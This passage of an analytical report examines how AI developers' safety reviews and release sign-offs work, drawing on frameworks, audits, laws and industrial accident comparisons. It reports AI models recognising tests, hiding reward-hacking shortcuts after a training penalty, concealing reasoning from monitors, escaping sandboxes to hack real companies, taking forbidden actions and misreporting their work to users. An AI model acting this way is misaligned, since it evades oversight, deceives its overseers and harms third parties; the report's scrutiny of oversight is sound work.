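Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes the approval process under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Reviewers send their feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, for final approval of the report. Anthropic then shares the approved report and the feedback with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If both executives have to approve, the officer can block approval, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do, though refusing might be difficult for someone who works under the chief executive.

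The trust has some independence from the company's profits. Fortune reported in October 2026, in an article on Anthropic's share structure, that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewer. Polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors without such a check, and the results were poor. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one outside assessor, the research organisation METR, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

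Anthropic also reviews models before its own staff use them, and the August report describes how. But for legal purposes Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz reports a criticism from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that this framework has no binding rules on internal use.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when safeguards are not ready. It first committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, and Calvin describes the new version as abandoning the commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Anthropic can still choose to delay a model, but if Calvin is right, that decision now depends more on the judgement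 of the people who sign and less on a rule that an outsider could hold them to.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft's 2025 framework is the clearest of these four on who signs. Staff document a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend whether to deploy it, and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. In Meta's 2025 framework, an unnamed leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards.

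At Google DeepMind, staff write a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, an "appropriate corporate governance function" must find the case adequate before general release. The company also extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that the evidence comes from automated tests and from specialist teams who try to get round a model's safeguards. "Governance function" could mean a committee or one executive, so an outsider can't tell whose refusal would stop a release.

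xAI's record shows why a framework is limited evidence about practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, although it had committed to sharing its test results. xAI had also put specific danger thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version. Grok 4's scores on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

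### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta has automated part of its product safety reviews, which are separate from the decision to release a frontier model. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features on apps such as Instagram. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

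Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. This division is sensible if the company can tell which features are low-risk, but the system's information about a feature comes from the team that built it. If the team doesn't realise that a feature could expose children's locations to strangers, the system may classify it as low-risk, in which case no human reviewer will see it. Meta could measure how often this happens by having people repeat a random sample of the automated reviews.

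In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation as it came to rely more on automated checks, according to Business Insider. A faster review isn't necessarily worse, since a person approving hundreds of routine forms may barely read them. The reports don't include figures on how many problems the human or automated reviews missed.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One of the four equally weighted groups of criteria, governance, covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and how audits and the board check them. One researcher graded governance, another graded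 the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary developer that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion. Its lead over the median is widest in governance, so most companies could raise their governance scores a great deal by adopting rules that a competitor has already published, without waiting for new research.

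Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, with Anthropic at 75% and no other developer above 25%. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and the researchers gave this less credit than a firm promise.

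The scores measure what a framework promises, not what the company does. A developer would therefore score well on impressive promises it ignores, or badly despite strict reviews if its framework is vague. The researchers also graded whether a process exists without grading whether it works, so a company could earn credit for audits by an auditor who knows nothing about AI. They acknowledge both problems. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third overall and second on governance.

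Some of the scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, and OpenAI has since added a second framework with new stages of review. The finding about unclear vetoes is less dated for OpenAI, because the 2025 framework they graded is still the one that describes who decides.

### What exactly a release decision approves

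A sign-off is a claim about a particular use, and an AI model can have millions of uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the unsolved problems. Standard practice is to state what a system is for, decide how much risk is acceptable, and then compare the measured risk with that limit before deploying. Even the first step is hard with frontier models, because what a model can do depends on how people word their requests, which tools they connect to it and what other systems it works with. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a model.

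The same problem affects internal use. Suppose reviewers approve a model as an assistant that answers employees' questions, and a month later an engineer lets it edit the company's code overnight. The model hasn't changed, but the original approval no longer covers what it is doing. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a new review when the way people can use a model changes significantly and the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, but someone still has to notice the change and decide that it is significant.

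Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions. To keep the project manageable, they also left out how companies record and report their decisions. Their list therefore offers little guidance on what to write down when closing a finding, although outsiders rely heavily on those records to judge a release decision.

### Which records outsiders can see

The public sees far more about an AI model's tests than it usually sees about a chemical plant's. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing what it tested, the results for each dangerous ability, its reasons for releasing the model, and the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise this information, most of which appears in system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on health advice, invented facts, attempts to get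 round the model's refusals and many other subjects.

These documents are arranged by type of test, which makes it hard to follow a single problem from discovery to repair. The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic publish with the records a chemical plant auditor would ask for.

| Record | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| List of findings | Test results and the weaknesses the company reports | The reviewers' full list, with how serious they thought each finding was |
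| Open items | General limits of the tests and safeguards | Who has to fix each problem, and by when |
| Closure reasons | The overall argument for accepting the risk | Why somebody judged each repair good enough |
| Dissent | Published criticism from outside assessors | Whether the company's reviewers disagreed, or leadership overruled them |

An outsider can partly trace one finding in the system card for the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI saw that the models had become easier to "jailbreak", or trick into answering dangerous requests, so it adjusted what they would refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly fixed. At the invented chemical plant, the record would have contained only the word "closed". But to judge whether the repair was good enough, a reader would also need to know how much resistance the reviewers had asked for and who accepted the remaining weakness.

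Reviewers' dissent is the hardest part of the record for the public to see. OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Suppose the group advises against two of ten releases, and the chief executive overrules it on one of them. The public would see nine releases, each with published reasons, and couldn't tell which one the reviewers had opposed. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

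OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, improves the record of accepted risks. It commits OpenAI to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. NASA's managers had no such list of conditions when they kept accepting foam loss from the space shuttle's tank. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers smaller disasters than the 2025 framework does, including those with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

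For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report behind such a justification. This works a little like an expiry date on an accepted risk. OpenAI doesn't have to update the report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, but planned release dates can slip. After a safety incident, OpenAI "may" also carry out a retrospective, if needed, to record lessons and deal with open action items. The framework therefore doesn't require OpenAI to check that those items were fixed, although OpenAI may do so in practice.

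### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the work, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to OpenAI's engineers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish its findings.

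Apollo has published its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions.

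These terms are much clearer than QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case was. Readers should at least learn that something is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the agreements, but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

The pilot is also more limited than what researchers had recommended two months earlier. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* called for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way for assessors to escalate serious concerns. Escalation matters most if an assessor finds a danger a week before a release, because a report published months later can't stop the release.

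### What rules require

Until recently, developers could choose whether to have a framework. The table lists the main legal and voluntary requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Internal review | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies have agreed to deadlines | Safety teams by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
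| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that also covers internal use | No annual audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's law | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | One way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |

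*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports the White House deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. These companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor who starts in early January may therefore have only the company's own rules to check the company against.

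California's law gives frameworks some legal force, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own. Stelling and colleagues point out, however, that what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and its rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California is still working out how to apply its law, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

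A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks could encourage vague ones. A developer that promises an outside test before every release breaks its framework if it skips one. OpenAI's 2025 framework would be very hard to break in this way, because it promises outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

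According to an August 2026 report by The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for following the European code, and the subsidiary's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The legal framework covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

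Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The first audits are due in 2028. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company that makes few firm promises will easily pass. The auditors would learn more by retesting a random sample of the findings that staff had closed before a release.

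## What an AI developer's clean sign-off can show

When an AI developer releases a model, outsiders usually get a system card full of test results and a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can ask the same questions about these as about the record of a restarted chemical plant: whether the tests could have found the danger, how staff closed the findings, whether the person who signed could have refused, and whether anyone checked the fixes afterwards. Much of the public evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI cancelled a release, two developers held back training, AI agents broke into outside systems, and outside reviewers publicly disagreed with a developer's safety argument.

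### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model, unlike a pressure vessel, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Models sometimes recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes an example from the Google model of that name. The model reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, because it would then become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason for it may not apply when no researcher is watching.

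In a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work, Anthropic (2025) expected that models in the near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment tests. It had already seen warning signs in two newer models. METR (2026), the research organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, raised the same problem in March about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the "sensitivity" of the alignment tests, which is similar to what a plant auditor would call detection power. METR thought evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

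METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when it signs off on a new model.

A rough calculation shows how much evaluation awareness can matter. Suppose that a safe model always passes a set of tests. A dangerous model recognises the whole set 60% of the time and then behaves well. When it doesn't recognise the tests, they catch it 90% of the time. The dangerous model therefore passes with probability 0.64 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If we were 80% confident that the model was safe before the tests, a pass would raise that to only 86%. More tests of the same kind would barely help, because the dangerous model would still pass whenever it recognised them, which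 limits the ratio to about 1.7. Recognition undermines all the tests at once, just as a wrong drawing undermines all five approvers who rely on it.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway. The institute said the model's awareness of the simulation might have influenced this behaviour, and it ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. An outsider can't tell from the 29.2% alone whether releasing the model was reasonable.

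Reviewers can also miss a danger because nobody has written a test for it. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could help a model mislead the people monitoring it. The benchmark that revealed this ability did not exist when Google released the model, so the record could not have listed the ability as an open or closed issue.

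Even good safety tests need enough time. In 2024 three OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May, as Ayag reported for the news site Rappler. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it accepted that the process may have been stressful for staff. The early party planning is weak evidence of a poor review, since a company with good reason to expect a pass could reasonably plan ahead. The complaint about rushed tests is more serious, but it comes from three anonymous people and concerns a process that OpenAI has since changed.

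### How developers close findings

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, gives outsiders a rare chance to see how a developer deals with objections. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. At least 11 of the original issues had therefore gone, and probably more, because some of the 12 in the published version were new.

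Anthropic explained that its edits after the review mainly clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. An auditor at the invented chemical plant would call these closures by document. Clarifying the text is a proper response to an objection that an argument is vague. But because Opus 4 and its safeguards stayed the same, the fall from 23 issues to 12 is evidence only that the report improved.

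Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks remained a significant open issue. METR replied that a model might pursue a harmful aim by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this scenario unlikely and accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was low.

In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the way the survey framed its questions and to its small sample, in which one answer can matter. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is like marking an open item "closed" in a plant's tracking system.

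METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, even though its published argument did not support it. Someone who heard only that an outside reviewer "agreed" would not know that the argument had failed.

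Google's documents on Gemini 4 Argon have a different weakness. The safety report is 217 pages long, but the shorter model card summarises the results of simulated attacks as having "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz often could not tell what the scores in the longer report meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always did better. A developer that chooses the comparison after seeing the results can make almost any finding look resolved.

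### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, such as editing a program's tests so they always pass. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, a monitor has a good chance of catching it.

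Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts as well as for taking them. The run was not part of any released model. In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. By the end of the run, terms to do with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, so anyone who counted only open discussion of shortcuts would have thought that the problem was mostly solved.

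The table scales these results to a starting total of 100 shortcuts, on the assumption that the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The number of mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, presumably because the 61% figure is based on word counts, and a model can use many words or few to mention a shortcut.

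In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, the frequency of such terms stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

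Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in hospitals, where units that blamed nurses for mistakes recorded fewer of them, but the causes differ. A nurse who keeps quiet about an error usually knows about it, fears the consequences and may tell an interviewer who promises confidentiality. The model may not have decided to hide anything, because training can make some words less likely without changing the behaviour. An amnesty might get nurses reporting again, but a developer would probably have to retrain the model. A penalty in training also affects every copy of the model, whereas somebody in a unit that blames nurses may still speak up.

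Anthropic has disclosed a milder case in a released model. It wrote in its pilot report that training had put some pressure on Opus 4, probably discouraging the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training in newer models, partly so that it could rely more on what those models wrote. The disclosure makes METR's open issue about unwritten reasoning harder to dismiss.

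### When a review stops something

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says OpenAI's safety team found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

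The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes OpenAI's decision to shelve a model as a rare case of a major developer doing so on safety grounds. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company would surely have wanted a new model to show. Shelving the model despite that incentive is strong evidence that OpenAI's tests can change a decision.

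The cancelled release is weaker evidence about how high OpenAI's bar is. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. Astra itself had done badly in the British tests. If the bar is partly that a new model must be no worse than the last, the last model's faults become the standard, much as NASA's engineers came to judge each damaged O-ring against earlier damage. OpenAI also cancelled the release during weeks of hostile headlines, and might have been less strict without them.

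Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year. A reader would want Astra's scores on the same two evaluations to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the problems.

Earlier in September, OpenAI had also paused training and some other uses of its most capable models until it had added precautions. The pause followed an incident in which an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The pause shows that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work, but the delay in stopping the run is less reassuring, because the alarm gave no protection until staff acted on it.

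Anthropic has also delayed a model's release to test it further. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2025 safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a large funding round and competitors were about to release their own models, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

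Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November 2026, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress.

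Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is harder to judge how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

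In the public accounts of these cases, company leaders either agreed with their safety staff or acted on their own initiative. Reviewers' independence matters most when they object and the chief executive wants to go ahead, but none of these accounts describes how such a dispute ended.

### What staff have said

David Robinson helped to draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw its safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026, after resigning, he criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes his view that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He objected to its habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and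 it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a week earlier.

Robinson's criticism matters because he produced the kind of record that outsiders rely on. In the news reports, he complained about haste and a lack of redundancy but did not allege that the 12 safety reports contained false statements. Even accurate reports can rest on too little work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of approach, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Without time to argue their objections, reviewers aren't free in practice to refuse sign-off, even if they have the power to object.

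Twelve launches are also too few to judge a review by how often reviewers reject a model. If one model in ten had a serious problem and reviewers stopped nine-tenths of those, they would still have a 32% chance of approving 12 models in a row. And developers usually publish system cards only for models they release, so readers can't tell from the cards how many models the reviewers turned down.

In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the claims that, in tests, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. It also reports that some insiders wanted new training to stop and that employees feared leaders would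 put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The Axios report suggests that employees have serious doubts that don't appear in published sign-offs. It can't show how common those doubts are, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. It also doesn't show that the reviews failed. If staff think a model is too dangerous to release and the company hasn't released it, the review may at least be protecting the public. The remaining danger depends on what the company lets the model do internally, where outsiders see much less.

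### What turned up afterwards

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that Google's models escaped from test environments run by a company called Irregular, using the same flaws that had let the other three developers' models out. Each developer might have honestly recorded that its tests were contained, but because the tests shared the same weakness, four such records would have been little better evidence of containment than one.

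Irregular told Axios that it had fixed all known issues on its side. A reader would learn more from an effectiveness check, in which another team tries to break out of the repaired environment, than from a statement that the issues are closed.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and determined that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each break-in took up one run, an auditor who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had a 98% chance of missing all three. Sampling works well for estimating how many ordinary repairs are unsound, but when a single rare event matters, somebody has to search everything. OpenAI has since announced a much broader review of what its models did during training and evaluation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following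 widespread security worries*.

The break-ins by Google's model happened in May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Its public record therefore contained no sign of them for about four months. Google said that it had made sure the affected companies knew and that the model had stopped in all three cases.

Earlier outside reviews had not ruled this out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. METR and Anthropic had also judged the risk of a catastrophe to be very low. A break-in at a few companies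 is consistent with that judgement, but it contradicts the broader claim that the agents were under control, which a hurried reader might have inferred from "very low risk".

METR's reviews are more than a formality. For the review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. QinetiQ, by contrast, approved the Nimrod safety case without reading any of the reports. But METR openly acknowledges limits on its independence. Any company in its 2026 pilot could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth developer took part and left. Companies could also remove confidential details. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and said that its need for good relationships with developers had affected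 its judgement. It depends on developers for access, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on the plants for their fees.

### How far older industries are a guide

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, but some of what makes a sign-off informative in those industries is missing in AI. A plant inspector can check a relief valve against an engineering code, whereas Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and safety practices that often conflict with established risk management. Developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. Mowshowitz thinks the major developers' decisions have been reasonable so far, but warns that this method fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe.

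AI developers also have less time to learn from each release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If staff had tested the fixes in Opus 5.5 after three months, as the invented chemical plant tested its alarm, they would have got the results well after the newer models came out. Aircraft engineers can study decades of crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened against which to check an estimate of "very low" risk.

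Developers do have some advantages. They can keep a complete log of what a model did and search it again when they learn what to look for, as Anthropic did with its 141,000 runs. They can run the same tests on an identical copy of a model long after its release. They can also introduce faults without endangering a working plant. Anthropic's pilot report includes trials with "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it.

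The comparison with older industries is strongest where a safety review record depends on people. An AI developer's staff work to launch dates, report to managers who want the product released, and can close a finding by rewriting a document or comparing the model with a worse one. None of this depends on how the technology works, so accident inquiries are a good guide to how an AI developer's record could mislead. They don't help much in judging how much a passed test proves, because an AI model, unlike a valve, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

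### Two release records

Suppose that two invented developers release similar models on the same day, and each publishes a one-page record of its safety review.

| | Clean record | Dated record |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 40 recorded, 40 closed | 46 recorded: 29 fixed and retested, 8 limited by new safeguards, 5 accepted with a named executive's reasons, 4 open |
| Open items | None | Each has an owner, a due date and a temporary restriction |
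| Reviewers' advice | "The safety group recommends release" | Four reviewers recommend release and one objects |
| After release | Not mentioned | A different team will retest 30 of the 37 fixes within 60 days |

One open item in the dated record is that the model sometimes reports running software tests that it never ran. The fix is due on 15 January, and until then a person must approve every change the model makes to code. The reviewer who objected wrote that the model had recognised most of the alignment tests as tests, so its good results proved little. The chief executive still released the model, but gave written reasons and barred it from working unsupervised on the company's own systems until staff had built harder tests.

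Many readers would find the clean record more reassuring, but whether they are right depends on how often reviews are hasty. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for each review outcome.

| | Clean record | Dated record with minor open items | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review, safe model | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Careful review, dangerous model | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Hasty review, safe model | 95% | 4% | 1% |
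| Hasty review, dangerous model | 90% | 8% | 2% |

If every review is careful, the clean record is slightly better evidence of safety than the dated one. Starting from 0.80, the clean record raises confidence that the model is safe to 0.98, and the dated record raises it to 0.94. If 30% of reviews are hasty, for safe and dangerous models alike, the clean record raises confidence only to 0.86, while the dated one still raises it to 0.93. With these figures, the dated record is the better evidence once more than about 4% of reviews are hasty. This is because hasty reviewers seldom write down a dissent or a list of unfinished work, so the dated record is stronger evidence that somebody looked hard.

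The content of the record matters as well as its form. If the dissenting reviewer had warned that the safeguards against biological weapons didn't work, and the chief executive had not answered, the dated record would be a reason not to use the model. A clean record would also deserve more trust if the developer let outsiders retest the issues it had marked as closed.

Developers could learn to imitate the dated record too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined developer would find hard to game, and a company could easily add a mild dissent and four harmless open items. Keeping up the pretence would be harder once the due dates arrived. If the item on false test reports is still open on 16 January, with a new date and no explanation, readers have a reason to lower their confidence, whereas the clean record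 gives them no date on which they could find out they were wrong.
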